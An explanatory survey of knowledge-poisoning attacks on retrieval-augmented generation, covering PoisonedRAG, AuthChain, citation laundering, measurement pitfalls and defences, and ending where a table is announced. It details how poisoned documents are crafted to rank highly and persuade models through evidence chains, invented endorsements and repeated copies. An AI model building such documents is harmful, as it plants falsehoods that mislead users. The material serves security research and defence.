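# Knowledge poisoning of retrieval-augmented generation through false chains of evidence, authority and citation

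## How retrieved documents shape an answer, and how they can be poisoned

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a large language model answers a question using documents fetched for that question, instead of relying only on what it learned in training. Developers adopted RAG because a model's training data stops at some date and models sometimes invent facts, and outside text helps with both problems. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which described the first attack of the kind covered here, lists Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity among the services that work this way. Because the model is meant to treat the documents as evidence, anyone who can write one of them has some influence over the answer.

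In knowledge poisoning, an attacker adds false text to the collection so that the system gives a false answer to a question the attacker has chosen. The simplest poisoned documents only state the false claim. More careful ones add what readers usually take as signs that a claim has been checked, such as connected facts, the name of an institution, other documents that agree, or a reference to a trusted source.

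### From question to answer

A RAG system has a knowledge base (the collection of documents), a retriever (the component that ranks documents for a question) and a generator (the language model that writes the answer). Before any question arrives, the retriever turns every document into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. It then turns the question into a vector too and compares. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, write the comparison as

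$$S(Q,T_i)=\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(T_i)\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $T_i$ is a document, and $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders, the networks that produce the vectors. $\mathrm{Sim}$ is usually the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) or cosine similarity (the same sum after scaling both vectors to length one). The retriever keeps the $k$ documents with the highest scores from the knowledge base $\mathcal{D}$:

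$$\mathcal{E}_k(Q;\mathcal{D})=\mathrm{TopK}_{T_i\in\mathcal{D}}\;S(Q,T_i)$$

Most experiments set $k$ to 5. The system puts the top-$k$ documents and the question into one prompt, and the generator answers from that prompt. It does not use the rest of the knowledge base, which may contain millions of documents.

A toy example with two-dimensional vectors shows the arithmetic. Suppose someone asks what year a town's bridge opened. The true answer is 1931, and the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6). All vectors below have length one, so the dot product of any two equals their cosine similarity.

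| Document | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| History of the bridge, with the date 1931 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.960 |
| Poisoned page with the date 1913 | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.936 |
| Road traffic in the town | (1, 0) | 0.800 |
| Fish in the river | (0, 1) | 0.600 |

With $k=2$ and no poisoned page, the generator reads the history and the traffic page. When the attacker adds the poisoned page, it ranks second and displaces the traffic page, so it reaches the generator without having to rank first. The generator now reads two different dates, and neither formula can determine which is right, because similarity measures what a text is about, not whether it is true.

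### What the attacker can and cannot do

Training-data poisoning, an older problem, corrupts the examples a model learns from and so damages its parameters. Knowledge poisoning does not change the parameters and can take effect as soon as the system indexes the poisoned document.

Prompt injection is closer to poisoning, since it too can arrive inside a retrieved document. But prompt injection plants an instruction telling the model what to output, while poisoning plants a claim, so a filter that looks for commands would miss a paragraph that gives a wrong date in ordinary prose. The two can overlap. HijackRAG, an attack that *One Shot Dominance* (2025) uses for comparison, puts an explicit instruction into the poisoned document. Security practitioners still treat them as separate categories. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that the 2026 risk list from OWASP, a software security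 organisation, has separate entries for prompt injection, for data and model poisoning, and for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings.

Most papers on knowledge poisoning share a threat model, or set of assumptions about the attacker. The attacker knows the question that users will ask, has picked a target answer (the false answer the system should give), and can add one document or a few. The attacker cannot control the generator, the retriever, the user's wording or the existing documents. Lu and colleagues allow exactly one added document per question. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compares seven attacks that aim at a particular answer. All seven require knowing the question, but none requires seeing the knowledge base or the inside of the model. Three of them also require the retriever's parameters, which is called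 white-box access (black-box attacks do not need it). White-box access is plausible because many retrievers are free to download.

Who can write to a knowledge base depends on where its text comes from. The public can edit Wikipedia, and Zou and colleagues cite an earlier study's conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5 percent of its documents. A system that draws on the open web also takes in fake news stories and purpose-built sites. Fewer people can write to a company's private files, but any insider with write access could add false text. Lu and colleagues leave open whether any particular deployment grants such access, which laboratory success rates do not measure.

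### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

Zou and colleagues reduced the attacker's problem to two conditions. A poisoned text must be among the top-k texts retrieved for the target question (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the model to give the target answer when it is the only text the model reads (the generation condition). Their method builds each text from two parts, one that closely matches the question and one that carries the false claim.

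The comparisons on Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google searches, show why both conditions matter. Text that matched the question but made no claim reached the top-k every time, but produced the target answer 3 percent of the time. The false claim without the matching text produced it 69 percent of the time, and the full method 97 percent. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the false claim alone reached 100 percent, so the matching text added nothing.

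The paper's best-known figure, 97 percent, is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the target answer. It was measured in early 2024 on Natural Questions, with Google's PaLM 2 as the generator and 2,681,468 genuine texts in the knowledge base. The corresponding rates were 99 percent on HotpotQA and 91 percent on MS-MARCO, a set of Bing queries. When the experimenters reworded each question before retrieval, the rate on Natural Questions fell only to 87 percent, so the attacker did not need the user's exact phrasing. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed version at the USENIX Security Symposium, by which time PaLM 2 was obsolete.

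The attacker added five texts per question, as many as the generator read, and this matters more than the size of the knowledge base. On Natural Questions, the poisoned texts filled 96 percent of those places, and millions of unpoisoned documents are no help if none of them gets into the prompt. The default test therefore hardly measured what happens when a false claim competes with a true one. The generation condition doesn't cover this case either, since it concerns a text read in isolation.

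Extra poisoned documents clearly help PoisonedRAG a great deal, but a single one is sometimes enough. Lu and colleagues restricted the attack to one document per question and still measured success rates between 22 and 46 percent, though on small knowledge bases. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) reports that a single injected passage was enough to reproduce most of the attack's successes. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) therefore probably goes too far in describing PoisonedRAG as effective only when poisoned texts outnumber correct ones in the retrieval results.

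### What later testing changed

Zhang and colleagues ran the same tests on thirteen attacks and seven defences, with GPT-4o-mini as the default generator. Black-box PoisonedRAG had a 62 percent success rate on Natural Questions, compared with the 97 percent originally reported. Retrieval worked as well as before, but the false text was less persuasive, partly because GPT-4o-mini wrote it. When GPT-4.1 wrote the poisoned texts, the success rate rose to 84 percent with the same generator, which suggests that this attack gets stronger as writing models improve. Plain prompt injection had a 94 percent success rate on the same questions.

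In the benchmark's most quoted result, Zhang and colleagues added five texts supporting the correct answer for each target question, and PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62 to 11 percent. With thirty such texts it fell to 3 percent. They conclude that adding relevant, correct material to a knowledge base is a simple passive defence. The result deserves some caution, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the added texts and the experimenters put the target question at the head of each one to raise its similarity score. This gave the honest texts the same kind of ranking advantage as the poisoned ones, and thirty real reference pages on a subject would not rank as well. A version of CorruptRAG, an attack designed so that each document is effective by itself, still reached 50 percent against five added texts and 20 percent against thirty.

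A filter for unnatural text reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate only from 62 to 60 percent. TrustRAG reduced it to 5 percent by clustering the retrieved texts, discarding suspicious ones and then having the model weigh the rest against its own knowledge. But TrustRAG also made answers less accurate, because its filter often discarded every retrieved text even when all of them were harmless. Across ten generators, all since superseded, PoisonedRAG's success rate ranged from 54 percent for GPT-4o to 76 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

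Most of these tests also simplify the pipeline. Real systems usually cut long documents into passages (chunking) and often have another model reorder the results (reranking). *Confundo* (2026) notes that attack papers tend to use documents too short for chunking to matter, and *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that existing attacks lose much of their effectiveness once both steps are in place. Both papers then propose attacks that survive these steps, so the finding suggests that the old success rates were too high for real systems, but not that those systems are safe.

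### How studies measure success

Retrieval success rate is the share of targeted questions for which the poisoned document enters the top-k. Attack success rate (ASR) normally covers the whole path from retrieval to answer, but some papers measure only what happens after retrieval. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) measures success only when the document is already in the top-k. If a document entered the top-k for 80 percent of questions and succeeded in 90 percent of those cases, the conditional rate would be 90 percent and the rate over all questions would be 72 percent. Papers should report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, separately because a system can lower ASR by refusing to answer, which doesn't help users.

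Perplexity is a measure of how unnatural a text looks to a language model. For a text of $n$ words or word-pieces $w_1,\dots,w_n$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each word after reading the ones before it. If every word had probability 1/30, the perplexity would be 30. With the small 2019 model GPT-2 as the yardstick, *One Shot Dominance* reports an average of 69.9 for PoisonedRAG's texts and 381.1 for HijackRAG's. A filter set to catch the second kind could easily pass the first. Values computed with different models are not comparable.

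Deciding whether an answer counts as a success sounds trivial and is not. Zou and colleagues used substring matching: the attack succeeds if the target answer appears anywhere in the output. Other studies add that the correct answer must be absent. Many now ask a second language model, the judge, whether the output adopts the false claim. For the bridge, with 1931 correct and 1913 as the target, the rules diverge quickly:

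| Output | Target appears | Target appears, correct answer absent | Judge of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1913. | success | success | success |
| Older sources give 1931, but the current record gives 1913. | success | failure | success |
| One page gives 1913, but that is wrong; it opened in 1931. | success | failure | failure |
| It opened the year before the First World War. | failure | failure | success |

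*PURPOSE* (2026) documents two real outputs of this sort. In one, the answer hedged between the true and the false claim, and the stricter string rule counted it as a failed attack. In the other, the wording of the false answer contained the correct one, so that rule could never have counted a success, even though the output plainly endorsed the falsehood. This problem matters especially for attacks in this field, because a document that presents its claim as a correction makes an answer that mentions both versions more likely.

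Judges also make errors, and they need a definition of success. Papers differ on hedged answers. *PURPOSE* counts them towards ASR, while *Architecture Matters* (2026) counts a success only if the output does not also give the correct answer. Judges agree with human labels fairly well, but not consistently. Lu and colleagues had three annotators label 300 outputs and found agreement with their judge of 0.81 to 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a blinded audit of 100 outputs, *Prevented is Not Protected* found agreement of 0.74 on whether the output endorsed the target answer but only 0.40 on the label for the correct answer, with uncertain cases excluded from both figures. Simple matching can also come close to human judgement. For PoisonedRAG with GPT-4, it gave an ASR of 97 percent, compared with 92 percent from human readers. Differences of a few points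 between papers that use different scoring methods therefore mean little.

### Four kinds of link

An authentication chain is a series of links that makes a claim look verified. The phrase echoes AuthChain, the name of the attack in *One Shot Dominance*, though the paper uses the terms "authority" and "chain of evidence". It is unrelated to cryptographic authentication. There are four kinds of link, and the false date for the bridge can illustrate each.

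Facts within a single document can support one another. A page might name the engineer, the builder and the river in a consistent story that places the opening in 1913. Covering everything the question mentions helps the page rank, and it gives the generator a complete account where genuine documents may hold only fragments.

The page might also attribute the date to a county archive or a recent official review, a claimed endorsement that the attacker can invent. According to *One Shot Dominance*, models tend to give answers that fit what they learned in training, and an authoritative name with a recent date is meant to outweigh that tendency.

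To create agreement among documents, an attacker needs several differently worded pages that all give the date as 1913. These pages take up places in the top-k and look like a consensus. Their agreement supports the date only if each page has a separate basis for it, which is called source independence, so five pages by one attacker count as one source.

Citation connects the claim to a source the reader already trusts. For example, an answer might give the year as 1913 and cite an encyclopedia whose entry gives 1931. This is called citation laundering, and an attack called CiteShade uses it. It targets the reader as much as the generator, because people are less likely to check a claim when a familiar name appears beside it.

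A truthful article about the bridge would also connect its facts, name the archive, agree with other accounts and cite them, so a filter cannot simply reject text that looks well supported.

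## Do language models prefer linked and endorsed evidence? The chain-of-evidence study

AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance*, grew out of an earlier experiment on which texts language models follow. In *What External Knowledge is Preferred by LLMs?*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2024) borrowed the idea from criminal procedure that evidence that decides a case must be relevant to it, and that the separate pieces must support one another. They called text with both properties a chain of evidence and predicted that a model would follow it even when the prompt also contained irrelevant or false material.

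### What counts as a chain of evidence

Most of the experiments use multi-hop questions, which combine several facts, like those in HotpotQA. One example in the paper asks in which state a drugstore business with Warren Bryant as CEO operates. Chang and colleagues extract three features from each question. The intent is the kind of answer the user wants, here the state where a business is located. The evidence nodes are the key entities in the question ("drug stores", "CEO" and "Warren Bryant"). The evidence relations are the links between those entities, here that the drug stores have a CEO and that the CEO is Warren Bryant.

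GPT-4o extracted the features from each question and then checked whether a text contained them. Only a text with all of them counted as a chain. The check does not test whether the text is true, so a page that places the business in the wrong state passes as easily as a correct one. It also does not consider who wrote the text, so the study does not measure the effect of authority.

### Accuracy with full and broken chains

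Chang and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from each of two similar benchmarks, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. Both supply the supporting text for each answer, and that text passed the check for 1,336 questions. They then made two broken versions of each passing text. In one, they deleted sentences that mentioned the question's entities until the text failed the check. In the other, they kept every sentence but made entities vague, for example by changing "hotel company" to "business organization". GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama2-13B, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, all now several generations old, answered the questions from each version. Irrelevant text made up from zero to three quarters of their input.

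With a full chain, the models answered correctly 92.0 percent of the time on average, 22.5 points more than with deleted sentences and 16.3 points more than with vague entities. As the share of irrelevant text rose from zero to three quarters, accuracy fell by 1.8 points with full chains, compared with 12.9 with deleted sentences and 9.0 with vague entities.

Results for individual models varied widely around these averages. On 2WikiMultihopQA, with three quarters of the context irrelevant, Qwen2.5-32B scored 91.9 percent with full chains and 22.2 percent with sentences deleted from them. Deleting sentences made little difference to Llama2-13B, which scored 96.5 and 95.3 percent on the same benchmark without irrelevant text.

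### Chains that lead to a false answer

For the deception test, Chang and colleagues replaced the correct answer with a false one of the same type, such as Canada for the United States, and counted how often the models adopted it. With full chains, the models did so in 85.4 percent of cases on average, 20.6 points more than with deleted sentences and 16.2 points more than with vague entities. On HotpotQA without irrelevant text, GPT-4 gave the false answer in 86.5 percent of cases with a full chain, 52.2 percent with deleted sentences and 59.0 percent with vague entities. For Llama2-13B, deleting sentences made almost no difference (78.2 against 76.9 percent). The paper marks this gap as statistically significant, though it amounts to about nine questions out of 676.

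Models gave the false answer supported by a false chain almost as often as they gave the correct answer supported by a true one, with an average difference of 6.6 points. But in the false-chain test, the models saw no evidence for the correct answer. A separate test added false statements to texts that supported the truth. As the false share of the context rose from zero to three quarters, accuracy fell by 18.0 points with full chains and by about 24 points with either broken version. A full chain of true evidence therefore protects models somewhat against false statements, but far from completely.

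Chang and colleagues also altered the features one at a time, using only GPT-3.5 and HotpotQA. The table shows their results averaged over the different amounts of added text.

| Text | Correct answers, with irrelevant text | False answers adopted, with irrelevant text | Correct answers, with contradictory text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 90% | 84% | 80% |
| Entities made vague | 77% | 78% | 64% |
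| Relations removed | 80% | 63% | 21% |
| Intent removed | 56% | 54% | 51% |

Removing the intent did the most damage when the added text was merely irrelevant, as expected, since the passage that matches the intent usually contains the answer. The 21 percent in the last column is the paper's best evidence that links matter in themselves. Without relations, GPT-3.5 mostly stopped following the true account once contradictory text was added, even when that text made up only a quarter of the context. This is the steepest drop in the table, so it would be good to see it repeated on a second model.

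### Structure or information?

Chang and colleagues attribute the gaps to the features of a chain, but their broken texts also contain less information. Deleting sentences cut the average HotpotQA text from 4.0 pieces of evidence to 2.1, and the average 2WikiMultihopQA text from 3.4 to 1.9. A model with about half the evidence should do worse however it is arranged. Vague wording also removes information, even though it keeps the length. A reader who learns only that the Oberoi Group is a "business organization" cannot confirm that it is the hotel company in the question.

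One odd result supports this objection. On 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-4 answered 67.7 percent of questions correctly from texts with deleted sentences. When false statements then made up a quarter of the context, its accuracy rose to 86.0 percent. The false statements may have helped by restoring some of the missing background, even though they got the answer wrong. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), a study of how evidence changes models' confidence, found that incomplete evidence usually acted like complete evidence with a weaker effect, as one would expect if models respond to how much relevant information they get.

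A cleaner test would keep every sentence but shuffle their order, or spread them across unconnected documents. Even that would not fully separate the two explanations, because the statement that Warren Bryant is the chief executive is both a link in the chain and a fact. The study therefore supports the modest conclusion that models tend to follow text that covers everything a question asks about, whether or not it is true. It does not establish that they respond to mutual support between pieces of evidence as a court would.

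An attacker can use this result without knowing which explanation is right, but the explanation matters more to a defender. If completeness explains most of the preference, fuller genuine documents should compete well with poisoned ones.

### Using chains to attack and to defend

Chang and colleagues tested their features in three practical settings, all on HotpotQA. In the poisoning trial, they had the model that writes PoisonedRAG's false texts include the target question's features in them. The average ASR rose from 62.6 to 73.6 percent. It rose for every model, with increases ranging from 7 points (Qwen2.5-32B) to 16 points (Llama3-70B).

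The defence trial started from InstructRAG, which asks the model to explain how the documents bear on the question before relying on them. Adding texts that presented the correct answer as a chain of evidence raised accuracy from 52.2 to 79.4 percent and cut ASR from 42.0 to 6.2 percent. These effects are large, but the experimenters gave the correct answer to the model that wrote the protective texts. A real defender does not know the answer to every question in advance, and one who did could store the answers instead. The trial therefore gives stronger evidence that true chains can outcompete false text than that the defence could be deployed.

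In the remaining trial, a reranker favoured search results that covered more of the question's features, and average accuracy rose from 67.4 to 77.8 percent. The paper acknowledges that no step verifies the answer inside a chain. On a poisoned knowledge base, such a reranker would probably promote the documents an attacker had written to cover the question.

### References, tone and relevance

Other experiments test whether models respond to signs of authority. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of bias triggers in news, counts a credential as a trigger for authority bias when it replaces evidence. A nutrition expert's warning is therefore a trigger when given without evidence, but not when the expert reports a published study with its sample size and effect. A poisoned document can imitate either kind of statement, since an attacker can invent the study as easily as the expert.

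In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested the effect of references directly. They wrote contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and collected real web paragraphs on both sides. A model read one paragraph from each side and answered the question. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. They then had another model edit the paragraphs and compared the change in win rate with the change from adding a meaningless closing line that thanked the reader.

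Adding scientific references or other information, or making the tone more objective, had a neutral or negative effect. Edits that tied the paragraph more closely to the question raised the win rate substantially, even when they left the content almost unchanged. This fits the modest reading of the chain-of-evidence study, that models favour evidence because it covers the question. However, the models date from 2023, and similarity to the question strongly predicted win rates for all of them except GPT-4, the most capable. Wan and colleagues also withheld the web address, publication date and page headings, so they tested the effect of references inside the text, not the identity of the source.

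### Source names

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, varied the identity of the source and held the rest constant. They created 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, buildings and organisations, so that a model could not know the answer from training. They put each version in a plain table, attributed the tables to invented sources and asked 13 open-weight models to choose. Their measure is the change in the probability of an answer when the source labels appear:

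$$SP = P(A\mid C') - P(A\mid C)$$

$A$ is one of the two answers, $C$ is the context without sources and $C'$ is the same context with them. In the earlier bridge example, suppose a model assigns 1913 a probability of 0.40 when neither date has a source. If that rises to 0.65 when the context attributes 1913 to a government register and 1931 to a social media user, the preference for the register is 0.25, or 25 points.

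All 13 models favoured a claim with a source over one without. Eleven ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Repetition could reverse this order. When two social media users each supplied a copy of the same table, every model favoured them over the government source, with an average change of about 34 points. Two copies from a single user had nearly the same effect, about 30 points. When the experimenters listed both users above a single copy, the change was only about 6 points. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, and very little to the number of sources.

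The names of real news outlets also affect models' choices. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, asked 12 models to choose among a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each of 3,855 news events. Swapping the outlets' names among the articles noticeably shifted the choices, mostly towards articles labelled with the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Smaller models showed weaker preferences. The models also transferred a preference from an outlet's name to its web address or social media handle when the two looked alike. Khan and colleagues point out that impersonators could exploit this.

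The newest evidence comes from agents that run their own web searches. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, on choosing products, hotels and research papers. One analysis covered pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other and the agent picked only one of the two. When the worse item came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it tended to avoid, agents picked the worse item a median of 68 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when the sites were reversed. Switching to a preferred source label, with the title and content unchanged, raised selection for every model in every domain. The effect therefore persists in newer models, though choosing a hotel is quite different from deciding which of two dates is true.

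### Expert titles, rankings and dates

The findings on individual experts conflict. Schuster and colleagues found that adding an academic title to a person's name had only a weak effect. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) found a strong one in *Who Endorsed It?*. They added one line to exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, saying that a person of a given rank thought a certain answer was right. Without an endorsement, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3 percent of questions correctly on MedQA, a medical benchmark. Accuracy dropped by 1.9 percentage points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, and by 35.6 points when a board-certified physician did.

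The pattern is less consistent than this example suggests. Qwen-2.5-14B did better on algebra problems with an endorsement of a wrong answer than with no endorsement, whatever the endorser's rank. It scored only 29.5 percent unaided on questions with five options, and much of the improvement may therefore be noise. Mammen and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are no less susceptible, but they read the answers directly from the probabilities of the option letters. This gives the models little chance to reason, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they behave in use.

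Two differences between the studies would make titles look more influential in Mammen and colleagues' results than in Schuster and colleagues'. A physician's rank is directly relevant to a medical question, while an academic title is little evidence that someone knows the budget of a fictional building project. Mammen and colleagues also presented a single endorsement with no rival, whereas Schuster and colleagues gave each answer a source.

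Khan and colleagues found that models were inconsistent about numerical credentials too. The models reliably favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure based on citations, but some preferred news outlets with more followers and others preferred those with fewer. The models also responded differently when an outlet's age was given in years rather than as a founding date.

Dates also affect ranking. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, had seven models rank 100 passages per query, then added invented publication dates and had them rank the passages again. They dated the first-ranked passage 1926 and each passage below it one year later, ending at 2025. The top ten became newer by between 0.8 and 4.8 years on average, depending on the model and the collection. A complete reversal would have made them 90 years newer. Since the top ten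 started with the oldest dates, any reshuffling would have made them newer, so part of the shift may reflect ordinary variation between rankings. In a second, more informative test, the researchers took pairs of equally relevant passages and dated the model's first choice 1980 and the other 2025. The choice reversed in up to 25 percent of pairs on average. Both tests measured ranking, so neither shows that a recent date makes a model believe a claim.

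### Where the evidence on authority disagrees

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from where the cue appears. Wan and colleagues put references inside an argument and saw no benefit. The studies that attached a source's name to the whole text, as a search engine or database might, found clear preferences. An attacker can always write references into a document, but can attach a source's name to it only by impersonating that source or where the system accepts a document's description of itself. So a strong preference for government labels does not prove that the words "according to the county archive" in an anonymous page will have the same effect. *One Shot Dominance* tested invented endorsements of this sort inside the poisoned document.

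*Belief in Authority* (2026) argues more broadly that earlier tests inserted fake references and expert labels artificially, and so failed to capture how the bias arises in practice. This criticism applies less to poisoning, because attackers also insert such cues artificially.

The studies also differ on whether instructions help. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, which made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess credibility and disregard repetition, which weakened the effect of repetition but did not remove it. Further training of one small model, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect by up to 79.2 percent. Song and colleagues had more success when they used a prompt that countered preconceptions about the source, and when they supplied information missing from an item. They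 suggest that models rely on a source's reputation when the content leaves gaps. If that also holds for factual questions, an invented endorsement should have the most influence where genuine documents provide little information.

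## A single document with an evidence chain and an invented endorsement: AuthChain

The chain-of-evidence study found that language models tend to follow text that covers everything a question asks about. Its lead researchers then built AuthChain, an attack that exploits this tendency, and described it in *One Shot Dominance*, published in the Findings of EMNLP in November 2025. AuthChain uses only one poisoned document per question, compared with PoisonedRAG's usual five. The document covers everything the question asks about and includes an invented endorsement. The prompt also contains four other documents, some of which may give the correct answer.

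### Why a lone false document tends to fail

The paper's example is a question whose correct answer is Kosovo. An attacker writes a document that gives Nagorno-Karabakh instead, and the attack fails for three reasons. Several other retrieved documents mention Kosovo, and models are more likely to give an answer that several documents share. The model also learned about Kosovo's declaration of independence in training, and it is more likely to follow documents that agree with what it learned. Finally, attackers often paste the question into a document to make it rank well, which makes the text look unnatural.

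The results in *One Shot Dominance* only partly support its claim that pasting the question into a document makes the document less credible during both retrieval and reasoning. PoisonedRAG, which pastes in the question, reached the top five slightly more often than AuthChain did. A pasted question may reveal an attack to a person or a filter, but it did not hurt retrieval here.

### How AuthChain builds the document

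AuthChain first uses a language model (GPT-4 in most of the experiments) to extract the question's intent, its key entities and the relations between them. Three stages follow, each aimed at a different obstacle.

The first stage produces a short passage that gives the target answer and makes the question's intent explicit. If the question asks for a city, the passage is clearly about which city it is. This should help the document rank well and draw the generator's attention once it is in the prompt.

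The next stage turns that passage into a full chain of evidence. One model call, the judge, compares the passage with the list of entities and relations. If anything is missing, the judge lists what to add, another call revises the passage, and the judge checks it again. The loop took 1.3 rounds on average. The finished chain is meant to outweigh the other retrieved documents.

In the last stage, AuthChain writes a separate statement in which an institution relevant to the subject endorses the target answer on a recent date. The researchers took this idea from social psychology experiments that found people defer to authority. The recent date suggests that the document is more current than the model's training data. AuthChain then joins the statement to the evidence chain, and the attacker adds the result to the knowledge base.

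In one of the paper's worked examples, the question is which French ace pilot and adventurer flew an aircraft called L'Oiseau Blanc. The correct answer is Charles Nungesser, and the target answer is Georges Guynemer, another French ace. The chain connects Guynemer, his career and the aircraft in a coherent story, and the endorsement claims that an aerospace federation confirmed it in 2025. The story is impossible because Guynemer died in 1917, ten years before L'Oiseau Blanc set out across the Atlantic. The judge could not detect this because it only compares the passage with the question, but checking the dates against an independent source would reveal the error.

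### The main experiment

The researchers used the 100 questions that Zou and colleagues had assembled for each of HotpotQA, MS-MARCO and Natural Questions, along with each dataset's original knowledge base. The Contriever retriever supplied the top five documents. The answers came from three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) and three models with downloadable weights (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and DeepSeek-V3). The paper swaps the labels "open-source" and "closed-source" for these two groups.

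One baseline was PoisonedRAG, limited to one text per question. The other, from *HijackRAG* (2024), manipulates retrieval so that the system carries out an attacker's commands. A HijackRAG document contains a copy of the question, text meant to divert the model from its task, and an instruction to give the target answer, but no evidence for that answer.

The researchers also tested each part of AuthChain separately. The table gives the average ASR across the six models, calculated from the paper's results.

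| Poisoned document | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one text | 59.5% | 44.8% | 56.2% |
| HijackRAG | 56.0% | 36.0% | 43.7% |
| Evidence chain alone | 72.5% | 56.7% | 61.8% |
| Endorsement alone | 77.3% | 58.0% | 55.2% |
| AuthChain (both) | 87.0% | 81.5% | 77.8% |

AuthChain beat PoisonedRAG by 21.7 to 36.7 points and HijackRAG by 31.0 to 45.5 points. The paper gives the largest gain over HijackRAG as 46.5 points, but its table yields 45.5. AuthChain's success rates also varied less across models, from 74 to 90 percent, while HijackRAG's ranged from 18 percent for Llama3-70B on two datasets to 77 percent for GPT-4 on HotpotQA.

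These are small samples. The usual 95 percent margin of error for a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ questions is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points either way for a rate of 87 percent and 8 points for 78 percent. Averaging over six models does not shrink the margin much, because all six answered the same questions with the same poisoned documents. AuthChain's lead over the baselines is too large to be due to chance, but differences of a few points between models mean little.

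The scoring rule is a bigger concern, because the researchers used substring matching, which also counts outputs that mention the target answer only to reject it. *Prevented is Not Protected* measured this effect on HotpotQA with one PoisonedRAG document per question. The target answer appeared in 60 of 100 outputs from Llama-3-8B, but a judge model found that only 35 endorsed it. Nobody has published the same comparison for AuthChain's original outputs, so its true success rates could be noticeably lower. Lu and colleagues later used a judge model to score AuthChain on four small models and measured success rates of 53 to 83 percent, though with much smaller knowledge bases.

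An attacker doesn't need GPT-4 to write the documents. When Qwen2.5-32B or Llama3-70B replaced it, the average attack success rate on HotpotQA fell only from 87 to about 82 percent. Both models ran on a single consumer graphics card.

### What the chain and the endorsement each contribute

An attack can fail because the document never reaches the generator or because the generator does not follow it. The retrieval results help distinguish these causes. The perplexity figures are averages over the three datasets.

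| Poisoned document | Retrieved, HotpotQA | Retrieved, MS-MARCO | Retrieved, Natural Questions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one text | 100% | 93% | 97% | 69.9 |
| HijackRAG | 100% | 81% | 87% | 381.1 |
| Evidence chain alone | 99% | 89% | 93% | 30.4 |
| Endorsement alone | 99% | 68% | 65% | 61.3 |
| AuthChain (both) | 98% | 91% | 94% | 33.4 |

The endorsement alone reached the top five for only about two thirds of the questions on MS-MARCO and Natural Questions. Adding the chain raised this to more than nine tenths. The researchers present the chain partly as a way to outweigh competing documents, but it also makes the endorsement more likely to be retrieved and included in the prompt.

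Dividing the ASR by the retrieval success rate gives a rough estimate of how often a document succeeded once the generator had read it. The estimate is too high if some outputs contained the target answer without the document's help. On MS-MARCO, the estimate is 85 percent for the endorsement alone, 64 percent for the chain alone and 90 percent for both. On Natural Questions, the figures are 85, 66 and 83 percent. The endorsement seems to be more persuasive than the chain on these two datasets, and adding the chain makes little difference to persuasion. But the retriever probably missed the endorsement on questions where genuine documents matched best, which would make the endorsement look more persuasive than it is.

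On HotpotQA, by contrast, every version of the document reached the top five for at least 98 percent of questions, so retrieval cannot explain the differences in ASR. Combining the parts still raised the ASR by about 10 points over the endorsement alone. This fits the idea that chains help most on multi-hop questions.

GPT-4's results on MS-MARCO are the clearest sign that the endorsement does more than help retrieval. GPT-4 gave the target answer for 49 percent of questions with the chain alone and 84 percent with the endorsement added, while retrieval success rose by only two points. However, the chain and the endorsement each state the target answer, and Schuster and colleagues found that repeated text strongly influenced models. The experiment did not test repeating the answer without invoking an authority, so repetition may explain some of the increase.

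The researchers present AuthChain as stealthy, but they did not run a perplexity filter or ask people to spot the documents. AuthChain's low perplexity may gain the attacker little against such filters, because the one in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark already let through nearly all of PoisonedRAG's attacks, even though PoisonedRAG produces less natural text.

### The test against remembered facts

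The researchers separately tested whether an endorsement can outweigh what a model learned in training. They took 600 question-and-answer pairs from HotpotQA and kept the 118 questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly without documents. For each question, they replaced the correct answer in a genuine document with a false answer. They made a second version of this altered document with AuthChain's authority cues added, then mixed each version with unaltered documents that gave the correct answer.

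The table shows the ASR when correct documents made up half and three quarters of the total.

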